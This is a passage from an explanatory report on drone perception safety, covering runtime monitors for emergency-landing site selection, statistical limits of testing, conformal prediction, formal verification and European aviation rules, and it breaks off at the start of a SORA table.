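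Checksums cannot detect accidental labelling errors, because the files have not been altered. Label audits and independently labelled test images work at least as well against these errors as against an attacker, since nobody has tried to hide them. If a developer has records of which firm labelled which images, and under what instructions, finding one mislabelled path can help them find and correct all the others.

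## Can a drone detect its own perception errors in time?

Audits and tests before a flight leave some errors in a network. A runtime monitor separately checks, during the flight, whether to trust the network's output. Monitors can catch gross faults, such as a blurred lens or a drone flying higher than its network can handle. They are much less reliable at catching a wrong label in a clear image, and they often reject correct results. An alarm helps only if the drone can still switch to a safer action.

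### Propose, check, decide

In 2021, Guerin and colleagues divided the choice of a landing site for the medical delivery drone among three parts. A segmentation network proposes a site, a monitor checks it, and a decision module chooses what to do next. If the monitor accepts the site, the drone goes there. If the monitor rejects it, the decision module asks for another site, or aborts the flight when another attempt would be too risky.

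This division saves time because the monitor examines only the proposed site. On a desktop graphics card, the monitor took less than 5 seconds to check a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel piece of the image, but more than a minute to check the whole image.

The final landing decision can also follow simple rules that people can inspect. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) combines evidence on flatness, slope and obstacles from many images, then rejects any site smaller than the drone needs, however good it looks. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (2025) keeps its safety rules outside the perception network, so people can check why the system accepted a site. Neither method corrects wrong labels, so a rule against landing on roads has no effect if the network has labelled a road as grass.

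Aircraft engineers use a similar arrangement for other software that they can't fully test. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a switch that normally passes on a neural network's output but changes to a simpler fallback when a monitor finds a violation. The network steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. One rule raises an alarm only if the heading is more than 10 degrees off for about 10 seconds. That delay avoids false alarms on an aircraft rolling slowly along a runway, but a drone descending at half a metre a second would drop 5 metres in the same time.

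### What a monitor can examine

An input monitor checks the image, or the conditions in which the camera took it, before the drone uses the network's output. It might reject an image that is too dark, or one taken from a height that the training images didn't cover. It can't determine whether the network would have interpreted a rejected image correctly.

An internal activity monitor checks the intermediate values that the network calculates before it produces an output. Engineers first record the ranges of these values in cases where the network was right. In flight, the monitor raises an alarm if a value falls outside those ranges.

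An output monitor checks for answers that are uncertain, inconsistent or impossible. *Aerial AId Closeout Report* (Slagel, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) describes NASA's work on drones that would assess medical emergencies before an ambulance arrives. In one example, a detector draws a 100-pixel box around a "person" from a height of 300 feet (91 metres). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier cable example, someone 1.8 metres tall lying on the ground would span only 20 pixels, so the box must be wrong.

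Stronger checks are possible when the shape of the target is known. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests whether the runway corners that a network predicts fit the runway's real geometry. This can expose a faulty prediction even when the correct positions of the corners in the image are unknown. An emergency landing site, such as a lawn, usually has no standard shape to check against.

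Finally, a monitor can compare the network's output with a second source, such as a map or a laser sensor. This is the only one of the four approaches that adds new information about the ground.

### Running the network several times

The 2021 monitor measures how much a network's class scores, each between 0 and 1, change when parts of the network are switched off. Guerin and colleagues ran the network ten times on the same piece of image, each time switching off a random half of the units in certain layers, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. If the network has learned to recognise something well, the scores should barely change between runs.

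The monitor calculates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the road scores for each pixel, and accepts the pixel as "not road" only if

μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

The limit is one-eighth because the network has eight classes, and a random guess would give each class that score. A pixel with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03 gets 0.05 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.14, so the monitor rejects it. A pixel with a higher mean of 0.08 but a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 0.11 and passes. A pixel also has to pass the same test for parked cars and moving cars.

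If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 99.7% of them would lie within three standard deviations of the mean. This doesn't mean that an accepted pixel has a 99.7% chance of not being road, because the test measures how much one network's scores vary between runs. If the network labels a road pixel as grass with high confidence in all ten runs, the test will accept that pixel.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, typically off by about a quarter. If the first pixel's standard deviation came out as 0.023 instead of 0.03, its total would be 0.119 and the monitor would accept it.

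The 2021 paper shows results for two images and gives no accuracy figures. One image was taken at sunset, from a different height than the training images. The network missed much of the road, and the monitor flagged large parts of what the network had missed. Guerin and colleagues write that the monitor still failed to flag many areas containing roads.

### Measuring the effect on landings

In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) measured whether monitors lead to safer landing sites. They used 70 images from UAVid, testing each in its original form and with each of five distortions: changed brightness, fog, motion blur and two faults called "shifted pixels" and "pixel trap".

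The network first labelled a shrunken copy of the image, because labelling the full-size version took about a minute. Software then proposed sites away from roads, cars and buildings and ranked them. The monitor checked the best site first and moved down the list until it accepted one. If it rejected them all, the drone would by default stop its motors and open a parachute on the spot.

The simplest monitor reran the same network on a full-resolution crop of the image around the site. A second version added a rule for uncertain labels, under which a pixel that might be either tree or human still counted as safe, but one that might be either tree or road did not. Either version could also use repeated runs with dropout.

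The experiment counted humans as safe because the drone would come down under a parachute, so it doesn't show how well these monitors would protect someone standing on a lawn from a drone landing under power.

Guerin and colleagues used the correct labels to give each site a true hazard score. Sites with any road, car or building scored 1, and other sites scored between 0 and 0.5. The benefit of a monitor is the hazard of the site chosen without it minus the hazard of the site chosen with it. (Their printed formula reverses this subtraction, but they describe positive values as improvements.) The table shows the results for the high-resolution recheck alone.

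| Images | Unsafe sites caught | Safe sites rejected | Hazard reduction | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.12 s |
| Brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 | 0.62 s |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.099 | 0.49 s |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.59 s |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2.26 s |
| Pixel trap | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.087 | 2.57 s |

In fog, the recheck missed about a third of the unsafe sites. Under motion blur, it caught nearly all of them but also rejected half of the safe ones, so it made little difference to the final choice.

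Adding repeated runs on clean images raised the hazard reduction only from 0.144 to 0.148 but increased the added time from 2.12 to 34.53 seconds. This would be useless as a check during a descent, because a drone descending from 15 metres at half a metre per second lands in 30 seconds. Guerin and colleagues suspect that the method did poorly because their network had only two layers in which units could be switched off. Repeated runs might work better with a more suitable network.

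Catching more unsafe sites did not always make the landing safer. With all three checks combined, the monitor caught 91.2% of the unsafe sites in clean images but reduced the hazard by 0.132, less than the recheck did alone. In fog, combining the checks raised the share caught from 65.7% to 81.3%, but the hazard reduction fell from 0.099 to 0.067. A stricter monitor also rejects more good sites, which can force the drone to use a worse site or its parachute.

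Even without a monitor, the network's choice reduced the hazard by 0.502 on clean images, compared with opening the parachute on the spot. The benefit is large partly because the images show city streets, where coming straight down is especially dangerous. It would be smaller over farmland, where a parachute descent would be safer.

The recheck also had a built-in advantage because it restored detail that the first step had discarded. A newer network that could process the full image quickly would gain much of the same benefit without a monitor.

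### What newer monitors achieve

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few measured results from a drone in flight. The team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a drone that detects people at a landing site, using mannequins in place of people. A runtime monitor accepts the detector's output only if the drone is inside a permitted area, between 20 and 50 metres up, flying no faster than 10 metres a second, and with its camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

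In 587 hand-labelled images, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images that met the limits on height, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. A few simple measurements therefore give a large improvement, but only by discarding the harder images, for which the drone then has no usable answer. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. A landing drone must pass below 20 metres, where this monitor would reject everything the detector reports.

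On one flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, colour saturation and the variety of grey levels hardly changed, but the share of pixels at sharp edges was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison images. A simple threshold would have separated them. Milder blur would be harder to detect, and a sharp image of smooth concrete may also contain few edges. The researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights don't show whether an alarm would have led to a safe landing.

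*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on the same task. The team includes all three researchers from the 2022 experiment. The images are synthetic views of runways from a landing aircraft, so the percentages may not apply to drones. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table converts the published results into shares of the images the network got wrong and of those it got right, and the last column gives the error rate among the images the monitor let through.

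| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Aircraft's position and angle | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties, such as brightness | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal activity | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the last column at 20.2%, and the first two monitors do barely better. The monitor of internal activity is more selective. Using all three catches nearly half of the errors, but it also rejects so many correct results that the remaining results are only slightly more reliable.

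Monitors of image properties are more useful when something is plainly wrong with the camera or the weather. With the heaviest noise, the network made errors in 82% of the images, and the image monitor rejected every image. The monitor of internal activity caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values. But with a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong in 39% of the images, and the image monitor caught only 16% of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

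Speed is now less of an obstacle for some checks. *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception* (2025) describes a system that detects other aircraft and estimates its uncertainty about unfamiliar objects. The system processes more than 20 images a second on small onboard computers.

A monitor can also track how the drone flies. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues trained one to recognise erratic control signals, using more than 5,000 simulated flights designed to challenge obstacle avoidance. At best, 74% of its warnings of unsafe states were correct, and it caught 87% of those states. It gave up to 50 seconds' notice. This could help a drone that keeps changing direction in front of a tree, but probably not one that has mislabelled a road as grass, because that drone may descend smoothly.

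Most methods for detecting unfamiliar images judge each image separately. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) points out that these methods do not account for how the drone's movements affect what its camera will record next. An image taken from 50 metres may look normal even if the drone is about to descend into a dark courtyard unlike anything in the training data.

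NASA's project had planned many monitors, including checks for objects that appear in only a few images and for labels that keep changing, but Slagel and colleagues completed only a prototype with a small number of them. In one published example, the detector labels a restaurant sign as a pedestrian. Checks for brief detections or changing labels would not remove that error if the label stayed the same from image to image.

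### When the monitor makes the same mistake

Ten runs of one network are not independent checks. A network trained on labels that mark paths as grass, as in the earlier example, will probably repeat the error in every run, and at full resolution too. A monitor of the network's internal activity may also miss the error, because its record of "correct" results came from the same labels. SafeLand's filtering over time has a similar limit.

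A shared camera causes the same problem earlier in the chain. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that faults near the start of a perception system spread to later stages. Dirt on the lens can hide a person from the network and from every check that uses that image. An input monitor might detect the dirt, but only if the dirt changes the image enough to cross a threshold.

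Agreement between two images can be misleading for the same reason. In their landing tests, de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues measured reliability by how much the risks found from the descending drone overlapped with those found from a fixed height of 30 metres. A low overlap is a useful sign that something has gone wrong on the way down, but a high overlap is weaker evidence of reliability because a network can make the same mistake at both heights.

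Shared hardware can also make a detector and its monitors fail together. In the DLR flight tests, they all ran on the same computer, so a crash could have stopped them all. Torens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the separate hardware that certification would call for. For all these reasons, engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of a network and its monitor to find how often both will fail.

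### Maps and other sensors as checks

A map made from other data can reveal errors that a network makes with high confidence. *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS* (Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues) proposes comparing a drone's segmentation with a trusted map of streets and buildings. Satellite positioning can be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the software first slides the segmentation across the map to find the best fit. It then gives each pixel a plausibility between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the map and the network disagree. Where they agree, the value is close to 1 in the middle of an object and falls towards 0 at its edges, where segmentation is less accurate.

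This check could catch a whole road labelled as grass, which the dropout test may miss. It helps less near a kerb, where the plausibility is low even if the label is right. It also depends on an accurate, current map, and the damage-mapping work showed that building outlines can be far from the actual buildings.

Maps don't show people or moving cars, so Schmidt and colleagues propose judging those detections by their surroundings. In one example, they set the likelihood by hand at 80% for a person on a pavement and 10% for a person on top of a building. A planner that ignored "implausible" people could send a drone onto an occupied roof, so an unlikely detection should prompt another look and never remove the person from the map. The researchers have not yet tested the concept numerically.

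A separate sensor can provide current information that a map lacks. Lidar could reveal that a patch of "lawn" is a roof several metres above the street, but its distance readings alone wouldn't distinguish a flat road from a flat lawn. A thermal camera may help find people at night, but it won't measure whether a site is level. Designers therefore have to choose the second sensor for the error they want to catch. Schmidt and colleagues warn that extra sensors add weight and use power, which shortens the flight. Lidar can also give dangerously wrong readings, as the Amazon crashes showed.

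### What can the drone do after an alarm?

The taxiing aircraft in the study by He and colleagues can stop on the runway and contact a remote operator, but a drone in the air has to keep flying or come down, and both carry risk.

Hovering gives the drone time to take another image, but it uses battery power and requires a good position estimate. *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) describes a tiny drone that gets its position from a camera on a four-legged robot. When the camera lost sight of it, the drone drifted at about 14 centimetres a second, by up to 50 centimetres in total, while its software registered only 8 centimetres. If it kept drifting at that speed, the drone would cross SafeLand's 3-metre safety margin in about 21 seconds. Shorter interruptions may do little harm. On one flight, the robot's camera could not see the drone for almost half of the time, but the drone stayed within 45 centimetres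 of its planned path.

Waiting can also use up the time available. In *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026), a small drone docks with a larger one in flight. A check pauses the descent if the small drone finds the docking marker late. The pause prevented an unsafe approach, but some simulated attempts failed because time ran out. A drone's battery sets a similar limit on an emergency landing.

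Flying home requires working navigation and enough power, and the route may cross people or obstacles. The drone in Kettering, described earlier, hit overhead lines during an automatic return. *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025) notes that failures over densely populated areas remain a serious risk despite return-to-home procedures.

A parachute reduces the force of the impact, but the drone loses most of its control over where it lands. At 5 metres a second, a descent from 50 metres takes 10 seconds, and a steady wind of the same speed carries the drone about 50 metres sideways. From 120 metres, it would drift about 120 metres, far enough to reach a road. Flying away from roads before opening the parachute would help, but finding a suitable site may require the camera images that the monitor has just rejected.

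The original failure can also degrade the images. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) explains that a drone with a failed rotor spins rapidly and vibrates, which severely impairs its perception. If the drone turns once a second and its downward camera has an exposure of 1/500 of a second, a point 1,000 pixels from the image centre smears across about 13 pixels. Even if a monitor correctly rejects such an image, the drone still has to land.

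The decision module should therefore compare a doubtful site with the remaining alternatives rather than apply a fixed acceptance limit. If a site has a 10% chance of being a road and the parachute has a 40% chance of drifting onto one, the doubtful site is better, even though it would be unacceptable on a normal flight.

A remote pilot can sometimes spot an error that the software has missed. In the DLR design, the pilot sees the camera image, a warning light and a count of recently rejected images, and can abort the landing. Torens and colleagues suggest warning the pilot in stages before the drone leaves its permitted conditions, to allow more time to react. NASA's design also relies on a human reviewer in the near term.

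This safeguard needs a working radio link, which may be what has failed. Even a working link may be too slow. At the 8 seconds per image mentioned earlier, a drone descending at half a metre a second drops 4 metres between pictures. The pilot also usually depends on the same camera as the network. Fog or blur will be visible on the screen, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* warns that an attacker who manipulates the video feed could leave the operator unaware that anything is wrong. Showing distances measured by a separate sensor beside the video would give the pilot a way to notice when the picture doesn't match the real surroundings.

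## How much testing shows that perception is safe enough?

Engineers measure how often a perception system fails by testing it many times and counting the failures. A few hundred tests are enough to reveal a common failure, such as a network missing one person in 20. A failure that happens once in 10,000 landings is much harder to measure, because a test of ordinary size will probably end without one, whether the system is reliable enough or fails ten times too often.

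### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

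SafeLand's 60 field flights without a missed person therefore put an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/60, or 5% per flight. The true rate may be far lower, but 60 flights are too few to show it. Only flights with people in the landing zone count as tests, and Gross and colleagues don't report how many there were. If there were only 30, the bound rises to about 10%.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 landings takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, 500 times as many as in SafeLand's tests. If there is one miss, the number rises to about 47,000. A system has to be far better than the target to be likely to pass. One that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 landings without a miss, and even one ten times better has a 26% chance of at least one miss.

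### Why video frames don't count separately

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, points out. Images from the same video are not independent. If each of SafeLand's 60 landings took two minutes, at two images a second, they would produce 14,400 images. Counting each image as a trial would give an upper bound on the probability of failure of only 0.02%. But a network that fails to recognise someone in a grey coat on grey asphalt will probably fail in nearly every image of that person, so hundreds of images may add little more information than one.

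Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, estimated errors from 481 data points that came from only 7 runs. Their camera system guides an aircraft's fuel probe into a basket towed behind a tanker. A standard correction for similarity within runs divides the number of points by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of points per run and ρ measures how alike the points within a run are, from 0 to 1. There were about 69 points per run, so if ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 481 points would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

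Whole flights can resemble each other too. If the same three volunteers walk into the landing zone all afternoon in the same clothes, 20 flights test the network on three people.

### Tests cover only the conditions they sample

Dario and colleagues define the conditions for their runway-detection task as numerical ranges. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), descends at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and rolls by no more than 10 degrees either way. Results from within these ranges don't reliably show how well detection works when the aircraft is rolling by 20 degrees.

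For a drone that lands anywhere, the list of conditions is much longer. Four kinds of light, five of weather and ten of ground surface alone make 200 combinations, more than three times the number of SafeLand flights. Dividing the flights into groups raises the upper bound on the failure rate for each group. SafeLand flew 20 times in each of three environments, and 20 flights without a failure give an upper bound of about 14%.

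An average miss rate can be badly misleading if the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in real use. Suppose a network never misses anyone by day but misses 10% of people at dusk. Sixty daytime test flights would produce no misses. If one in ten of the drone's real landings takes place at dusk, it will miss someone in 1% of the landings where a person is present, which is 100 times the target above.

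### Multiplying along a chain of events

A wrong label causes harm only if other things go wrong as well, so engineers can test each step separately and multiply the results. Suppose a drone needs an emergency landing once in 10,000 flight hours, the network presents a dangerous site as safe in 5% of those landings, and the monitor fails to reject 20% of these bad sites:

1/10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1/1,000,000

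This is one harmful landing choice per million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take three million hours of flying without one.

The 20% must be the monitor's failure rate when the network is wrong. If the monitor makes the same mistakes as the network, it fails every time the network is wrong, so the last factor becomes 1 and the rate rises fivefold, to five per million hours.

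The harmful rate can also rise without such an extreme failure. Suppose fog affects 10% of landings. The network fails 32% of the time in fog and 2% in clear air, and the monitor fails 65% of the time in fog and 15% in clear air. The averages are still 5% and 20%. But because fog affects both at once, the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.65, or about 2.4%, more than double the 1% that comes from multiplying the averages.

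Testing the monitor therefore requires network errors. If the monitor caught all 14 of 14 errors, its failure rate would be below 20% with 95% confidence. If the network errs in 5% of landings, collecting 14 errors would take about 280 landings. The network missed nobody in SafeLand's flights, so they don't show how well a monitor would catch a missed person.

### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of landings without endangering anyone, and it can repeat the same conditions for different designs. In simulated refuelling, Jang and colleagues compared a controller that allowed for uncertainty with one that didn't. The first steered the probe through the centre of the basket in 45 of 50 attempts and the second in 34. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so this is good evidence that the first controller is better, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often that controller fails.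 Five failures in 50 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 22%, even if the simulator matches reality perfectly.

Simulator errors can distort test results. In *SCORE*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested three shapes of keep-out zone around the walls of a foggy cave, with 50 simulated flights for each shape. The drone reached its goal safely 49 times with zones that closely followed the walls, compared with 35 and 27 times with two simpler shapes. The count of 35 was originally 42, but in seven of those flights the drone had passed through a wall because the simulator didn't stop it. In another flight, the simulated drone travelled 219 metres, at up to 66 metres a second, in a cave about 40 metres long. Kim and Kim found and corrected these errors only because they checked the flight paths as well as the scores.

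When segmentation is tested in simulation, the simulated images are a bigger problem than the simulated physics. SafeLand's 200 simulated landings without a failure give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate of the planner and landing logic, but no bound for the segmentation network, which was not used in them.

### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on easy cases, so engineers can instead use software that searches for the hardest ones. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses the tasks of a competition, run since 2024, in which entrants write programs that try to make a simulated drone fly dangerously close to obstacles. The programs place boxes in a 70-by-40-metre area, and a widely used open-source avoidance system has to fly a mission through them. The score depends on how close the drone comes to a box and how much the dangerous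 layouts differ, so an entrant can't win by exploiting the same weakness repeatedly.

Surrogate-assisted methods speed up the search by using a fast approximate model to predict which layouts are worth running in the slower simulator. Amazon's test with the cart and the second drone, described earlier, was a similar search, but people designed it and it used real aircraft.

Engineers can turn the number of failures found in such a search into a failure rate only if they also know how often each kind of layout occurs. For example, a layout that turns up once in 50,000 flights and causes a crash half the time contributes one crash per 100,000 flights.

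A search is most useful for finding faults to fix. A long search that finds none is encouraging, but only about the hazards the software could create. For example, a program that arranges boxes will never test perception against a cable or a pale road that looks like bare ground.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to a network's output. Engineers collect a calibration set of labelled images that the network didn't train on and measure the network's error on each. They sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of failures they will accept. That error becomes the margin for every new output. With 99 images and an α of 10%, it is the 90th smallest error.

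If a new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lies within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds for any network, although a poor one gets a very wide margin. A small α still requires a lot of data. For an α of 1 in 10,000, at least 9,999 calibration images are needed.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, some of them from Airbus, used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that detectors draw around runways, because later steps in the landing system need the whole runway inside the box. The original detectors scored 97 to 98% on the usual accuracy measure, but only about 1% when a box also had to enclose the entire runway. The researchers set a target of 70% and reached 74 to 77%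 by moving each side of the box outwards by an average of 7 to 12 pixels. A real landing would need a much higher target, and so larger boxes.

The guarantee depends on new images resembling the calibration set, and fog alone can invalidate it. Kim and Kim used real data recorded on roads to calculate margins for measured distances to obstacles, aiming to cover the error in 90% of scenes.

| Condition | One margin for all weather | Margin adjusted to visibility |
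|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Light fog | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| Dense fog | 76.2% | 92.6% |
| Snow | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Rain | 89.6% | 83.1% |

Adjusting the margin to the measured visibility fixed the problem in dense fog, where the average margin grew from 2.4 to 3.2 metres. The result for light fog stayed well below the target, and the result for rain got worse. Kim and Kim's method matches one that is given the weather, as they emphasise, but both methods fall short in light fog and rain.

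A change from simulated to real images can weaken a guarantee more. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) estimated a spacecraft's position and orientation from pictures. They set a 90% guarantee using computer-generated images, then tested it on photographs of a model spacecraft. The guarantee held for 80.4% of the photographs in soft light and 66.0% in harsh light. For 18.1% of the photographs in harsh light, the answer excluded the true position and nothing in the output revealed the error.

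The researchers then used software to make the computer-generated images look like the photographs and calibrated again. This raised the two figures to between 92 and 94% and cut undetected failures to about 3%, but the margins had to grow from a radius of about 11 pixels to roughly 100 in the examples shown. The method needs no labelled photographs, but Chenni and colleagues acknowledge that without them nobody can check whether it has worked. A drone developer who trains and calibrates in simulation would have the same problem.

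An error margin also can't help with an object that the network hasn't found, because there is no box to enlarge. To limit misses, engineers can use the same method to lower the score at which the network reports a person until it would have found, for instance, 95% of the people in the calibration set. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a test-flight alarm whose miss rate engineers can choose in advance. A lower miss rate usually means more false alarms, and the people in the calibration set still have to resemble the ones the drone will meet.

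### Formal verification

Formal verification uses proof instead of samples. One method, abstract interpretation, passes ranges of values through a network rather than single numbers. If one step of the network calculates 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every step gives limits on the final scores. If a pixel's lowest possible score for "road" is above its highest possible score for "grass", no image within the starting ranges can make the network label that pixel as grass.

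The ranges tend to widen at each step, so in a large network they can become too wide to prove even a true claim. The starting ranges also have to be narrow. A typical proof covers one image and slight changes to it, such as every pixel becoming up to 1% brighter or darker, so the next image needs a new proof.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), of this and other kinds of evidence. EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, from May 2024, concludes that, except in systems with very few inputs, most of the properties engineers can currently verify are local ones like these. One of the study's test cases, a collision-avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu, is an exception because its input is a handful of numbers about the drone and the other aircraft, whereas a colour image of 1,024 by 576 pixels contains about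 1.8 million numbers. The study reached this cautious conclusion about scale even though Numalis, one of the three organisations that carried it out, sells a verification tool.

Perception is also hard to verify because nobody has a formula for which pixels show a person, a problem that faster software won't solve. Engineers can write "keep at least 150 metres from the other aircraft" as a formula and try to prove that a system obeys it, but without a formula for what a person looks like, a program can't prove "never label a person as grass" for all images.

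### Does good test data exist?

Most of the methods above depend on data that represent real flights. To study how a developer could check this, the MLEAP team drew on more than 80 publications and tried methods on photographs of aircraft damage, air traffic control speech and ACAS Xu. None of these methods directly measured whether a dataset was complete. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness, and no method could isolate even a few of them. The results were useful only when experts interpreted them carefully.

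The team also describes a conflict between covering rare cases and representing normal ones. If one landing site in 1,000 has someone lying on the grass, a representative set of 400 images will probably contain no such person, so the network can't learn to recognise one. Adding 100 examples helps the network but makes the set unrepresentative. For testing, developers can correct this by scoring rare cases separately and weighting each score by how often the case occurs, if they know that frequency.

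A second part of the study examined generalisation, which is how well a network's results carry over to data it hasn't seen. Mathematicians have derived upper bounds on how much accuracy a network could lose on such data. The bounds were precise enough to add confidence in the test results for networks of moderate size, but they were inconclusive for deep networks, the kind used to segment images. The consortium adds that an accuracy figure of 95% means little until someone has examined the 5% of cases the network got wrong.

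The consortium recommends combining proofs, statistical tests and trials in realistic conditions to assess robustness, meaning steady performance when images are noisy or unusual. This is reasonable, but the consortium does not say how much each kind of evidence should count.

### Evidence from a working fleet

A large fleet collects evidence and exposes rare errors quickly. At 6,000 flights a day, roughly Amazon's pace by the earlier estimate, a failure that happens once in 100,000 flights occurs about every 17 days. An operator with 20 flights a day would see the same failure about once in 14 years and might reasonably think the system had no such fault. Failures may also come in clusters, because every drone in a fleet usually runs the same network. The first snowfall, for example, could affect hundreds of flights in one morning.

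The larger fleet would complete 30,000 flights in five days, but nearly all of them would be normal. If each flight lasts ten minutes, the fleet flies 1,000 hours a day. At one emergency per 10,000 hours, it would make an emergency landing every ten days, so collecting 30,000 emergency landings would take more than 800 years. On the same assumptions, the chain of events above would produce a harmful landing choice about every 2.7 years, or every 200 days if the monitor always fails when the network does.

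An operator can get far more evidence by running the landing software in the background on every flight and recording which site it would have chosen. Someone then has to check those choices, because a miss that causes no accident does not show up in the records. Checking 100 randomly selected choices a day would cover 30,000 in ten months. Many would show the same streets, so they would count as fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

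In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect falling performance and changes in the data after a system enters service. The paper doesn't say how many flights or checks would be enough.

### After a software update

A run of 30,000 trials without a failure is direct evidence only about the version of the software that was tested. Retraining a network can change any of its internal numbers, so a version that gets better at recognising cyclists may get worse at recognising people in wheelchairs. EASA lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways AI systems can differ from conventional software. Conventional updates can also be dangerous. The two Amazon drones that switched off their motors in the air had recently received one.

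Frequent updates also limit how low a failure rate an operator can demonstrate from its fleet's flights. At 6,000 flights a day, the fleet must fly for 50 days without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the operator changes the network every 30 days, each version makes only 180,000 flights. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show a rate below 1 in 60,000.

The operator can still use some of the earlier work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images and having people examine every place where a hazard label has changed. If the two versions differ on 200 of 30,000 landing sites, a small team can check all 200. This comparison finds new errors efficiently, but it won't find errors that both versions share. It is also a fair test only if the new network didn't train on those recordings, and developers especially want to train on difficult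 recordings from the fleet.

Developers have to produce other evidence again when they retrain a network. A conformal margin is calculated from the old network's errors, and a formal proof applies only to the old network's internal numbers. Even an unchanged network can need new tests if its task changes. The MLEAP consortium advises developers to repeat their checks when the requirements for the whole system change after deployment, for example when an operator approved for daytime flights begins to fly at night.

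## What do aviation authorities and standards require?

Before a drone can fly over a city, an aviation authority has to accept its test results. Authorities mostly assess the flight as a whole, considering how big the drone is, who is underneath it and what happens if it fails. In Europe, detailed aviation rules specifically for machine learning are still drafts.

### The medical delivery drone under SORA

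European law divides drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights, by light drones at a safe distance from people, need no authorisation. "Certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, are subject to rules like those for crewed aircraft. Many deliveries fall into the "specific" category in between, where the operator needs an authorisation and usually has to complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, developed this method.

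In 2021, Guerin and colleagues applied the method to their medical delivery drone, which flies beyond visual line of sight.

| Step in SORA | What determines the result | Medical drone |
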